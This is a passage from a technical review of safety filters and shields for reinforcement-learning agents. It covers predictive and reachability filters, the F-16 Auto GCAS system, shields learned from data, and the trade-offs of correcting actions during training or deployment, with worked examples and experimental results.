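- Each later set X_{i+1} contains f(x, u_i) + w for every state x in X_i and every error w in W.
- Every set X_i stays within the safety limits, and every action stays within the physical limits.
- The final set X_H lies inside the terminal set.

A predictive filter can correct the actions of any policy. If the proposed action can begin a safe plan, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it uses the closest action that can. The filter carries out the resulting action, u₀, and plans again at the next step. SafeMPC, the exploration method that always keeps a return plan, uses similar predictions but also plans the task itself.

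The search can find escapes that a fixed backup policy would miss, such as steering around the wall, but the plan has to be long enough to reach the terminal set. At 10 m/s, the car needs two seconds to stop, or 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. If the filter plans only 10 steps and its terminal set contains only stationary states, it cannot find a plan at any speed above 5 m/s, even on an empty road. The designer can extend the horizon, which takes more computation, or find a larger terminal set.

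The set W also affects how cautious the filter is. If the car may brake at anywhere from 4 to 6 m/s², the filter has to allow for the weakest braking, which increases the assumed stopping distance from 10 m to 12.5 m. If the real braking is only 3 m/s², the guarantee no longer applies.

If the search does not find a plan in time, the filter can fall back on its previous plan, as SafeMPC does, provided the errors have stayed within W. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that predictive filters usually need more computation during operation than other designs but less beforehand.

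Safety filters that prevent every crash can still differ in how often they interfere. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) examines three filters that use a backup policy and compares the sets of states in which each one stays inactive.

### Reachability filters

A reachability filter computes the largest safe set in advance. The designer supplies the dynamics, a limit on disturbances and a margin g(s) that is negative in every failure state. The computation finds a value V(s), which is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts in state s and always takes the safest action. This value satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

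V(s) = min( g(s), max over a of V(s′) )

where s′ is the state that follows action a. If disturbances can lead to several next states, the equation uses the one with the lowest value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the corresponding equation adds up rewards, so later rewards can make up for an earlier loss. The minimum in the safety version prevents this, so a single failure makes the value negative whatever happens afterwards.

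For the car, let g be the distance to the wall, negative beyond it. If the car is 12 m from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s, the safest action is full braking, which stops the car 2 m from the wall, so V = 2. At 8 m and the same speed, the car would need another 2 m to stop, so V = −2. In general, V = d − v²/10 while the car is moving towards the wall, which is the function h from the braking example. The reachability computation finds this function, so the designer doesn't have to derive it.

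A computer can solve the equation by dynamic programming. It stores a value for each point on a grid of states, starts with V = g, and updates every value until none changes. During operation, the filter looks up the value of the predicted next state. If that value is negative, the filter replaces the proposed action with either the action that has the highest value or the safe action closest to the proposal.

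As with the Lyapunov method, the grid becomes too large with many state variables. With 50 points per variable, six variables require about 16 billion values, or 62 gigabytes at four bytes each. The simplified F-16 model in the Guardrails tests has eight variables and would need 156 terabytes. Dynamic programming is therefore practical only up to about six state variables.

For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to approximate V. Many use a discounted version of the equation:

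V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min( g(s), max over a of V(s′) )

A discount factor γ below 1 makes repeated updates converge, but it also gives less weight to crashes far in the future. Oh and colleagues list applications that include walking robots, air traffic control and high-speed car racing. This wider range of uses comes without the safety guarantee, because an error in the network can make an unsafe action look safe. A grid also has small errors between its points, but engineers can estimate them more easily.

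A learned filter also has to find a replacement action quickly. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a fixed number of optimisation steps to search for the closest action that a learned safety function accepts. If the search finds none, a learned fallback policy takes over. For robot hands, *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) trains a second network to add small corrections to the actions of a trained policy. Training this network took about four hours and left the original policy unchanged.

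### What each filter needs

| Filter | Dynamics | Disturbance bound | Backup policy | Terminal set | Computing per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, explicit safe set | Model for one step | Needed if the model is inexact | Yes | No; needs the full safe set | Low: one prediction and one check |
| Simplex, simulated backup | Model for the whole manoeuvre | Needed if the model is inexact | Yes | Yes, the backup set | Moderate: one simulation |
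| Control barrier function | Model in which the action enters linearly | Needed if the model is inexact | Not in the basic form | No; needs a barrier function | Low to moderate: one small quadratic programme |
| Predictive | Approximate model | Yes | Yes, for the terminal set | Yes | High: an optimisation over H steps |
| Reachability, grid | Full model | Yes | No; the computation produces one | No | Low: a table lookup, after heavy computing in advance |
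| Reachability, neural | Usually a simulator | Disturbances in training | No; training produces one | No | Low to moderate: a few network evaluations |

Every design needs information about the system's dynamics but not about its task. The car's filter, for example, depends on the car's brakes and the position of the wall, wherever the car is going. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a major advantage because engineers do not have to verify the filter again each time the policy changes. The filter still needs an accurate model of the dynamics.

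### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-documented filter in regular use is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force introduced on F-16 fighters in 2014. It guards human pilots, not learned policies. Hobbs and colleagues classify it as a simplex filter that simulates its backup manoeuvre. The system predicts the aircraft's path if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system takes control, carries out the manoeuvre, and hands control back as soon as the aircraft is clear.

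In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, developers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, most recently in July 2020. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports a higher count of at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft from an executive at Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. Aviation Week (2026) reports that the US Navy plans to fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

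The developers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them with no protection.

Researchers in 1995 sought to define an unnecessary intervention by having pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They measured how much longer the pilots could have waited and still just cleared the ground, and chose a limit of 1.5 seconds from the results. If Auto GCAS acts with less time than this remaining, its developers do not count the intervention as a nuisance. For the car approaching the wall at 10 m/s, the same limit would allow a filter to take over no more than 25 m from the wall, which is 15 m before the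 last point where the car could brake safely.

The system is also designed not to intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or if a supporting component has failed. Pilots can switch it off or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low-level flight.

This record is strong evidence that a filter with a good model and a simple backup manoeuvre can work for years outside the laboratory. It is weaker evidence about learned policies, because a trained pilot rarely flies towards the ground by mistake, while a policy that learned without a filter may continually push against the same limit.

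### Filters around learned policies on real robots

In 2026, Muraccioli and colleagues tested a humanoid robot whose learned policy ran inside a barrier filter that used a quadratic programme. As in the F-16 tests, the filter did not prevent every violation, because its model did not exactly match the real machine.

*FAITH* (2026) instead uses a learned filter and a control pipeline for running it on hardware. In one demonstration, a robot had to keep out of a forbidden region after being pushed. It stayed upright when it could do so without entering the region. After a harder push, it deliberately fell away from the region, protecting its head and hands. Policies using the filter scored 99.98% and 100% for safety in two test environments.

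The demonstration also shows that a filter's behavior depends heavily on how its designer defines failure. If the designer had defined failure only as falling, the filter might have kept the robot upright by letting it step into the forbidden region.

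## How much a shield must know, and shields learned from data

A shield or safety filter needs a model, an emulator or a tested backup policy before it can correct anything, so run-time correction still requires prior knowledge. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics as "a requirement that is seldom met in practice".

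But a shield only has to cover what affects safety, which can be a small part of the task. The delivery robot's shield needs only the fact that crossing a wet ledge can cause a fall. In Pac-Man, leaving out the dots shrank one model by a factor of 10³⁸. The same shield also stays valid when the task changes. If the fee for the ledge doubled, a reward-maximising robot would have to relearn its preferences, but the rule about wet ledges would still be correct.

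However, a learner can use the same limited knowledge during training, as AlwaysSafe did with its abstract model of the safety variables. Both approaches need less knowledge because they separate safety from the rest of the task. Unlike training, a shield can protect a finished policy that cannot be retrained.

### What a faulty shield costs on the ledge

Suppose an agent always proposes the ledge, and a shield substitutes the long route whenever its sensor reports wet ground. Even if this rule is correct, the result depends on how accurate the sensor is and how cautiously the designer allows for its errors.

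| Shield | Return per trip | Falls per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 30 |
| Wet-ledge rule, perfect sensor | 9.6 | 0 |
| Same rule, sensor misses one wet trip in ten | 9.61 | 3 |
| Ledge blocked on 30% of trips, including all wet ones | 8.8 | 0 |

The faulty sensor lets the robot onto the wet ledge 10 times in 1,000 trips, and it falls on 3 of those crossings. A proof that the rule prevents falls would still be valid, but only under the assumption that the shield receives the true state. The return rises slightly because a wet crossing earns more reward on average than the long route, so an operator who watched only the return would mistake the fault for an improvement.

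The designer could compensate for the sensor's errors with extra caution, as in the last row. Compared with the faulty shield, extra caution gives up 810 units of reward per 1,000 trips to prevent 3 falls, or 270 units per fall prevented. The perfect shield gives up 100 units to prevent 30 falls, or about 3.3 per fall prevented. A better sensor would therefore be worth a good deal of money.

The damage also depends on the agent's policy. With the same faulty sensor, an agent that proposed the ledge on only one wet trip in ten would fall 0.3 times per 1,000 trips.

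### Learning from past failures

A designer who cannot write down the dangers can let the shield learn them. The simplest such shield records every state-action pair that ended in failure and blocks it from then on. The delivery robot would fall once on the wet ledge, after 3.3 crossings on average, and the shield would then stop it from crossing whenever the ledge was wet.

This works only if the same state comes up again. If the robot's sensor reports the water depth in whole millimetres from 1 to 20, each depth counts as a separate state, and the robot may fall 20 times before it has blocked them all. The list also doesn't account for probability. A single fall caused by a rare gust on the dry ledge would block that crossing permanently, as it would for Heger's worst-case learner.

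A neural network can extend the list to similar cases. Heck and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Bethell and others that trains a contrastive autoencoder, a network that learns a compact description of each state-action pair and separates the descriptions of safe pairs from those of unsafe ones. Training the network requires examples of both.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no list with a cost critic, a learned function that estimates the lowest expected future cost the agent can still achieve after each action. The agent carries a risk budget from state to state. If its policy would exceed the budget in expectation, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, just often enough to bring the expected cost back within the budget.

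Suppose the delivery robot may average 0.1 falls on each wet trip. The ledge costs 0.3 falls and the long route none, so the shield sends the robot by the long route with probability

λ = (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.3 − 0) = 2/3

The robot then crosses on one wet trip in three, which is the best policy for this budget. A classical shield would block every wet crossing. But if the critic estimates the cost of the ledge at 0.1, the shield lets the robot cross every time, and it falls three times as often as the budget allows.

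Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli prove an upper bound on expected cost that holds throughout training and depends only on the critic's accuracy. They report that the agent stayed safe during training in their experiments. The method assumes no knowledge of the dynamics, so the critic has to become accurate through experience. If the critic initially predicts no cost for any action, the method does not restrain the delivery robot before its first fall.

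### Looking ahead in a learned world model

A shield can also learn to predict where an action will lead. The bounded-prescience shield on Atari searched the game's own emulator. A latent shield searches a world model instead, meaning a neural network that has learned to predict the environment from experience. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, build on a method they introduced in 2023, called approximate model-based shielding. Their shield works as follows:

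1. The world model compresses past images and actions into a short list of numbers, the latent state. It learns to predict the next latent state and whether the agent will break a safety rule.
2. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield simulates many possible futures. Each begins with the proposed action and continues with a backup policy that the agent has trained only to avoid violations.
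3. The shield averages the predicted violations over these futures. If the average is below a limit, it carries out the proposed action. If not, it uses the backup policy's action.

The backup policy and the model both come from the agent's own experience, while the designer supplies the safety rule and the number of steps to look ahead.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove their guarantees for small tasks, where the agent can count how often each action led to each state instead of training a network. The guarantee holds once the agent has tried every action in every state a number of times proportional to

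(H/ε)² × S × log(AS/δ)

Here H is the look-ahead, ε the permitted error in the estimated risk, S the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the chance that an estimate is wrong. With 100 states, 4 actions, a look-ahead of 10 steps, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 900 million tries of each action in each state, before any constant factor. The tries include the dangerous actions, so on the real system the failures that the guarantee is meant to prevent would happen long before there was enough data to give it.

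In practice the method needed far less data. On small simulated tasks, both learned versions of the shield almost always reached the required level of safety, although some fell short on tasks with many states. Goodall and Belardinelli measured safety over only the last 100 episodes of training, so earlier violations do not count.

One test of the world-model version used Seaquest, the Atari submarine game. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Over five runs, the shielded agent scored higher than two other safety methods built on the same kind of world model, and it rarely broke the rule. Under a different rule, which good play mostly satisfies anyway, even an agent with no safety method had few violations. No theorem covers this version unless the world model is accurate enough, which is hard to check for a model of images.

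### Learning long-run safety from a one-step rule

Designers often know which individual actions are dangerous but not which plans lead to them. For example, they can specify that a driver must not move into a space where someone is standing, but it is harder to list all the earlier turns that would leave the driver no other choice.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, have the designer write only the one-step rule. The agent chooses among options, which are ready-made sequences of actions such as "drive north to the next intersection". A critic learns the probability that each option will finish safely:

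P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) × ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × P(safe | s′, o) ) ]

Here o is the option, a is its next action, s′ is the state that follows, and β(s′) is the chance that the option ends there. The rule supplies P(safe | s, a), and the critic learns the rest from experience. A ten-step option whose steps are each 99% safe would finish safely about 90% of the time.

The shield then multiplies the policy's probability for each option by that option's estimated safety, and rescales the results to add up to one. This lowers the chance of a dangerous choice without ruling it out. If the policy is equally likely to choose two options that are 90% and 10% safe, the shielded policy still picks the dangerous one 10% of the time. On the wet ledge it would do almost nothing. A robot that proposes the ledge with probability 0.99 would still take it with probability

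(0.7 × 0.99) / (0.7 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.986

and a robot that always proposes it would always take it.

The method did better in Ascari and colleagues' tests, where a simulated car had to avoid pedestrians on two city maps. On the smaller map, the car repeated its previous action 30% of the time whatever it chose, so braking could come too late. With a critic that learned alongside the policy, the car had 75% fewer violations than with a shield that applied the same rule one step at a time, and 80% fewer than a learner with a Lagrange multiplier. On the larger map, it had 83% fewer violations than the learner with the multiplier, and the car with the one-step shield never learned to reach the goal.

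A critic trained in advance reduced violations on the smaller map by 98% and 99% compared with the same two competitors. Ascari and colleagues do not report whether their totals include violations that occurred while collecting the critic's training data. In principle, the critic could learn with very few violations. The rule marks a step into an occupied space as unsafe before the car takes it, so the critic could learn that a route is dangerous without the car hitting anyone. This depends on a correct rule and accurate sensors, and the experiment had both.

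### Intervals and worst-case planning

In other tasks, the probability of each outcome is uncertain. A shield built from observed outcome frequencies can be misleading when the sample is small. If the delivery robot crosses the wet ledge five times, there is a 17% chance that it never falls, in which case the shield would rate the ledge as perfectly safe.

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues uses a range of probabilities instead. After five crossings without a fall, a standard 95% interval for the risk runs from 0 to 52%. The shield assumes the worst values in every interval, so it may overestimate the ledge's risk. As more data arrive, the intervals shrink and the shield becomes less restrictive.

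Counting outcomes alone can never show that an outcome is impossible. A million dry crossings without a fall are consistent with a gust that causes a fall once in ten million crossings. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore require the designer to supply either the list of possible outcomes or the smallest probability that any real outcome can have. If that minimum is 1%, 368 dry crossings without a fall are enough to rule out falls at the 95% level. If it is one in a million, the robot needs about 3.7 million such crossings.

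To limit the risk over a whole run, the shield keeps a budget, as the cost-critic method does. With each action, the agent declares how much of its remaining risk it will allow itself in each possible next state. The shield checks that the worst-case average of these amounts stays within the current budget. This avoids the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, in which a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms and the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in the other. Here the agent declares the amounts before the toss, so it can assign all of the risk to the left room and none to the right.

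Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows meets the safety limit, provided the true probabilities lie within the intervals. They also prove that some allowed policy comes close to the return of any policy that is safe for all the probabilities in the intervals. However, the declarations make the agent's choices harder to learn. On four tasks with known probabilities, Goodall and Belardinelli compared an earlier shield of this kind with their own simpler one, which limits the risk at each step. Agents using the simpler shield got more reward on all four tasks, including 26.3 against 19.0 on a grid with bombs.

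Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested robust shields on versions of three simulated tasks, using between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. The robust shields met the safety limit whenever the algorithm could construct them. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no policy passed, so the algorithm produced no shield. Shields built from plain frequencies often missed the limit at small and moderate sample sizes, even when rewards were high. Each measurement used only 15 test episodes, so the theorem is better evidence of safety than the experiment.

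All the samples came from a simulator, which let the researchers try dangerous actions as often as they liked. A simulator that covers only the safety-relevant part of the task would be enough. For a real robot, someone would have to build such a simulator or find records of earlier accidents.

### Adjusting the shield while the agent learns

Where there is no simulator, the agent has to gather the data itself. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows which outcomes each action can have but not their probabilities. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

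1. The agent acts behind the current shield and counts the outcomes of its actions.
2. Every 1,000 episodes, the algorithm turns the counts into intervals and computes the worst-case risk of each action over the next 100 steps.
3. The new shield allows actions with a risk of at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

A classical shield could keep the delivery robot from falling with just the list of possible outcomes. The probabilities matter only where some risk is unavoidable or acceptable.

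A cautious shield can prevent its own improvement. It blocks actions the agent has hardly tried as well as those that have proved dangerous, so the agent can't collect the data needed to tell them apart. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random. When they restricted exploration to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes on two of their five tasks. On the ledge, ignoring the shield during exploration would cause 0.75 falls per 1,000 trips for as long as the robot kept exploring, however accurate its shield became.

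One task rewards the agent for visiting a sequence of checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are riskier. The figures are averages over 100 repetitions.

| Shield | Reward after training | Unsafe episodes after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The adaptive shield was as safe as the one with perfect knowledge but allowed less than half the reward. Its safety depended heavily on how far it looked ahead. With a look-ahead of 6 steps instead of 100, 47.1% of episodes were unsafe. On another task, the agent had to choose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one that it then followed for 100 steps. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let it take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. No episodes were unsafe when the shield looked at least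 100 steps ahead.

More data did not always make the agent safer. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe after training, above the 5% limit. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent settled on a mediocre route early on. Flying it often narrowed the intervals there, which made the route look safer than untested alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it. Updating the shield more often made this worse, with 12.9% of episodes unsafe when updates came every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0% when they came every 2,000.

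The algorithm changes the shield only between episodes. Heck and colleagues proved that adding permissions during an episode can make a shield unsafe, even if each version is safe by itself. In their two-room example, with a failure limit of 50%, a shield could safely permit the fatal action in one room. But if the shield starts afresh in each run and permits the action in whichever room it sees the agent in, an agent that always chooses that action always fails.

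### Gaussian processes with a recovery policy

For a continuous system such as a robot, the designer may have a simple controller that is safe in a small region, but no good model of what happens outside it. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn that model with a Gaussian process in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. Like a simplex filter, their shield simulates its backup policy, but for each simulated step it predicts an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability, instead of a single state. It allows the proposed action only if every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the region where the backup policy can keep the system indefinitely.

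SafeMPC used similar predictions to plan its exploration. Here, the policy trains on short runs simulated by the Gaussian process, so it can try dangerous actions without taking them in the real environment.

The bound on a run's total risk is the sum of the small risks permitted at each step. If the permitted risk is 1 in 10,000 per step, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 90%. This guarantee holds only if the system starts in the safe region, the Gaussian process estimates its uncertainty correctly, and the predictions are close enough to a normal distribution for the ellipsoids to be accurate.

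By the end of training, the shield prevented every violation on all ten simulated tasks, while two constrained learners, CPO and a multiplier method, did not. On a task where a car had to climb a hill without hitting a wall, CPO was safe in 99.5% of episodes and the multiplier method in 88.4%. On one obstacle course, the figures were 93.9% and 0%. But the shielded agent also had violations early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data to estimate its uncertainty.

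The hardest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot described by 11 numbers. The shield overrode the learned policy at every step, so the backup policy alone controlled the robot, which earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright and none for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the quality of the backup policy and the small region in which it was known to be safe. They had designed the backup policy using a linear approximation of the simulator's own dynamics, so part of the shield relied on knowledge of a system that was supposed to be unknown.

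### Where the first data came from

Each learned shield replaces some of the designer's knowledge with data, and the data have to come from somewhere.

| Learned shield | Supplied by the designer | Source of the first data | Failures needed to collect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of past failures | A signal that marks failures | The agent's own actions | Yes, one for each blocked pair |
| Cost critic | Cost signal and budget | The agent's own actions | Yes, unless the critic starts out pessimistic |
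| World model | Safety rule and look-ahead | The agent's own actions | Yes; the theorem requires trying every action |
| Option critic | One-step rule and options | Runs before or during training | Not in principle, but some occurred |
| Adaptive intervals | Possible outcomes of each action | The agent's own actions | Not to start, but exploration beyond the shield causes some |
| Robust intervals | Simulator, and possible outcomes or their smallest probability | Simulated actions | Yes, but only in simulation |
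| Gaussian process | Backup policy and its safe region | The agent's own actions | Not if its uncertainty is correct, but some occurred |

A shield can avoid real failures from the start only if it begins with some outside knowledge of the danger. A shield that begins with only a cost signal or a record of failures must, like a constrained learner, observe harm before it can predict it. It can still reduce later failures, and many agents can use what one shield has learned.

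A learned shield is also weakest at the beginning of training, when an inexperienced agent is most likely to propose a dangerous action. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield, which assumes the lowest plausible risks, and tightening it as data arrive. That is sensible in a simulator, where early failures do little harm and provide useful data. A real delivery robot would do better to start with the ledge blocked in wet conditions and relax the rule only if someone else's data show that crossing is safe.

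## Correcting actions during training, at deployment or both

A shield can correct an agent's actions during training, at deployment, or in both phases. The choice affects both safety and what the agent learns. If the shield runs during training, the agent learns from the corrected actions. Otherwise, it learns to choose actions as if all of them will be carried out.

Suppose the delivery robot has a perfect shield that blocks the wet ledge. If the shield acts before the robot sets out, the reward for a corrected trip is 6, as usual for the long route. If it acts only when the robot reaches the ledge, the robot has to walk back before taking the long route, and the reward is 4.

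| Shield runs | Falls in training? | Deployment, if a correction costs nothing | Deployment, if a correction costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At deployment only | Yes | 9.6 per trip, no falls | 9.4 per trip, no falls |
| In training only | No | 9.65 per trip, 15 falls per 1,000 trips | 9.6 per trip, no falls |
| In both | No | 9.6 per trip, no falls | 9.6 per trip, no falls |

A robot that trained without the shield heads for the ledge on every trip. This does no harm if corrections don't reduce the reward, but if each one reduces it by 2, the robot loses that much whenever the ledge is wet, because it walks there and back. A robot that trained with the shield has learned that heading for the wet ledge gives a reward of 4 and the long route gives 6, so it goes straight to the long route when the ledge is wet. It would still do so if the designer removed the shield.

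If the robot receives no penalty when the shield corrects its actions, it doesn't learn which actions are dangerous in wet conditions. It still chooses at random there, as in the first section, so it starts falling again once the shield is removed. Designers can avoid this by penalizing the robot for each correction.

### Recording a corrected action

After each step, a learner stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If a shield replaced the action, the designer must choose which action to store. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. The table applies them to a wet trip on which the robot proposes the ledge and the shield sends it by the long route instead. The switch itself does not reduce the reward, and any penalty for a correction is 1.

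| Method | Stored record | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Wet, ledge, 6 | The two routes are equally good |
| Proposed action with penalty | Wet, ledge, 5 | The long route is better |
| Executed action | Wet, long route, 6 | Nothing about the wet ledge |
| Both | Wet, ledge, 5 and wet, long route, 6 | The long route is better |

If the robot stores only executed actions, its estimate for the wet ledge never changes. If that estimate starts at 10, perhaps because that is the reward for a dry crossing, the robot will keep proposing the ledge forever.

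Which action to store for training also depends on the learning algorithm. PPO, an on-policy algorithm, assumes that its data come from the current policy, and a substituted action breaks that assumption. Off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) can learn from actions that another policy chose. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore store the proposed action for on-policy learners and allow either action for off-policy ones.

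Hamilton and colleagues left a further option for future work, in which the learner would store the executed action together with an estimate of what the blocked action would have led to. On the wet ledge, that estimate would be a reward of 7, so without a penalty the robot would learn from it to prefer the ledge.

With continuous actions, the ambiguity affects whole ranges of proposals. If a filter forbids a car from accelerating, proposals of 1 m/s² and 5 m/s² both become 0 and earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this action aliasing. It does the most harm when the filter is the last layer of the policy network, because changing the proposal from 5 to 4.9 m/s² doesn't change the executed action and so produces no learning signal. When the filter is part of the environment, a second network, the critic, estimates the return of each proposal.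 Its estimates are only approximately equal for proposals that lead to the same action, so they can still provide a learning signal. In experiments, aliasing hurt policies with a built-in filter more, but with suitable remedies they matched or beat policies trained with the filter in the environment on a range of tasks.

A common remedy is to make the penalty grow with the size of the correction:

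reward used for learning = r − α‖u_proposed − u_executed‖²

With α = 0.1, the car loses 2.5 in reward for proposing 5 m/s² and 0.1 for proposing 1 m/s², so its reward improves as its proposals get closer to the permitted range. This penalty applies before anything has gone wrong, unlike a penalty for crashing.

Penalties become more important when the shield makes mistakes. Suppose the robot always detects the water, but the shield's sensor misses it on one wet trip in ten. Proposing the wet ledge then earns an average reward of 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.1, so the robot learns to prefer it. A penalty p for each correction reduces this to 6.1 − 0.9p, which is below 6 once p exceeds 1/9. However, if the shield also blocks safe actions, a penalty can teach the agent to avoid those too.

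### A drone trained with and without its filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared the arrangements on a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone. It had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds and earned up to 1 point on each of 250 steps, depending on its distance from a moving target. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so following the path exactly would break them. A predictive filter enforced the limits.

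Every policy was trained with PPO in five runs with different random seeds. Policies trained with the filter received a penalty of α times the squared correction and started each episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
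| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

Adding the filter only at deployment cut the ordinary policy's return from 222.1 to 200.2. Part of this loss came from obeying the limits, since the unfiltered drone earned points by flying outside them. But the policy trained with the filter in place and α = 1 reached 214.1 under the same limits, so about 14 of the 22 lost points were avoidable.

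The filter accounts for only some of those 14 points. A small penalty for violations, with no filter in training, recovered 10 of them. Returns also varied by 14 to 17 points between seeds and starting positions. The filter's effect on violations during training is far clearer, as they fell from 82.8% of steps to 0.22%. The remaining violations occurred because the experimenters let the filter exceed the limits slightly when it could not find a plan within them. There were no violations when the filter was on after training.

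Training with the filter took about five times as much computing per step. But the learner needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, so reaching that level took roughly twice as much computing overall. On a real drone, where every step risks a crash, needing fewer steps would matter more than the extra computing.

Without its filter, the policy trained with α = 1 could hardly fly the path, and its return fell to 31.2. With α = 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, which suggests that a strong penalty can remove the policy's dependence on the filter. However, every policy broke the limits when it flew unfiltered, including those trained with the largest penalties. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on.

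They then took policies trained in simulation and flew each one five times on a real Crazyflie with the filter on. The task was to fly a flat figure of eight twice in 15 seconds, and the maximum return was 375.

| Training | Return on the real drone | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 263.5 | 47.7% |
| No filter, penalty of 1 per violation | 311.7 | 14.3% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 316.1 | 6.3% |
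| Filter, α = 10 | 305.5 | 2.7% |

Training with the filter in place raised the return by 20% over the ordinary policy but by only 1.4% over the policy with a violation penalty. The guarantee was also weaker than in simulation, because the experimenters designed the filter for prediction errors up to 0.052. The largest error in their data was 0.127, but they treated the biggest values as outliers.

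### 880 agents and some unfair comparisons

When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce published comparisons between safe and ordinary learners, they found that the experiments favoured the safe methods. Some gave only the safe agents easier starting positions. Some made the ordinary agents continue after a crash, so those agents also had to learn to recover from it. Others tuned only the safe method's settings. After the team accounted for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

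The drone study is open to two of these objections. Its filtered learners started only in safe states, and its unfiltered learners continued an episode after breaking a limit, because ending episodes at the first violation prevented them from learning the task. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did test each change separately, and found that safe starting states significantly improved both learning speed and final return.

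Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents for their comparison, with ten random seeds for each combination of settings. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and four correctors. Two correctors switched to a backup policy, and two used a barrier function to make the smallest permitted change to the action. In each pair, one used an explicit safe set and the other simulated a backup manoeuvre.

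They also compared five training configurations. The table shows how PPO agents performed on two-dimensional docking after the experimenters removed the corrector, here a switching filter with an explicit safe set. A violation means exceeding a speed limit that decreases as the spacecraft approaches its target.

| Training | Successful dockings | Steps in violation per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No corrector | 47% | 132 |
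| No corrector, penalty for violations | 68% | 1.1 |
| Corrector | 83% | 155 |
| Corrector, penalty for corrections | 89% | 1.2 |
| Corrector, learner stores executed actions | 0% | 18 |

Agents trained with the corrector but no penalty docked often, but they were speeding on two thirds of their steps, at least as often as agents with no safety training. Adding a small penalty almost eliminated the speeding. The agents that stored executed actions failed every time, after an average of only 18 steps, and were in violation on every step.

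Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes come to depend on the corrector, meaning that their return and success rate drop sharply when it is off. With a switching filter that simulated its backup, unpenalised PPO agents docked in two dimensions 92% of the time with the corrector and 34% without it. Penalised agents fell from 73% to 46% on that task, but did equally well with and without the corrector in three dimensions. Agents trained with different random seeds often differed under the same settings, so a designer cannot rule out dependence by testing only one agent.

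This test can miss an agent's dependence on the corrector for safety. The unpenalised agents in the table succeeded 85% of the time with the corrector and 83% without it, and their return did not fall, so by this measure they were not dependent. However, they still relied on the corrector to stay within the speed limit.

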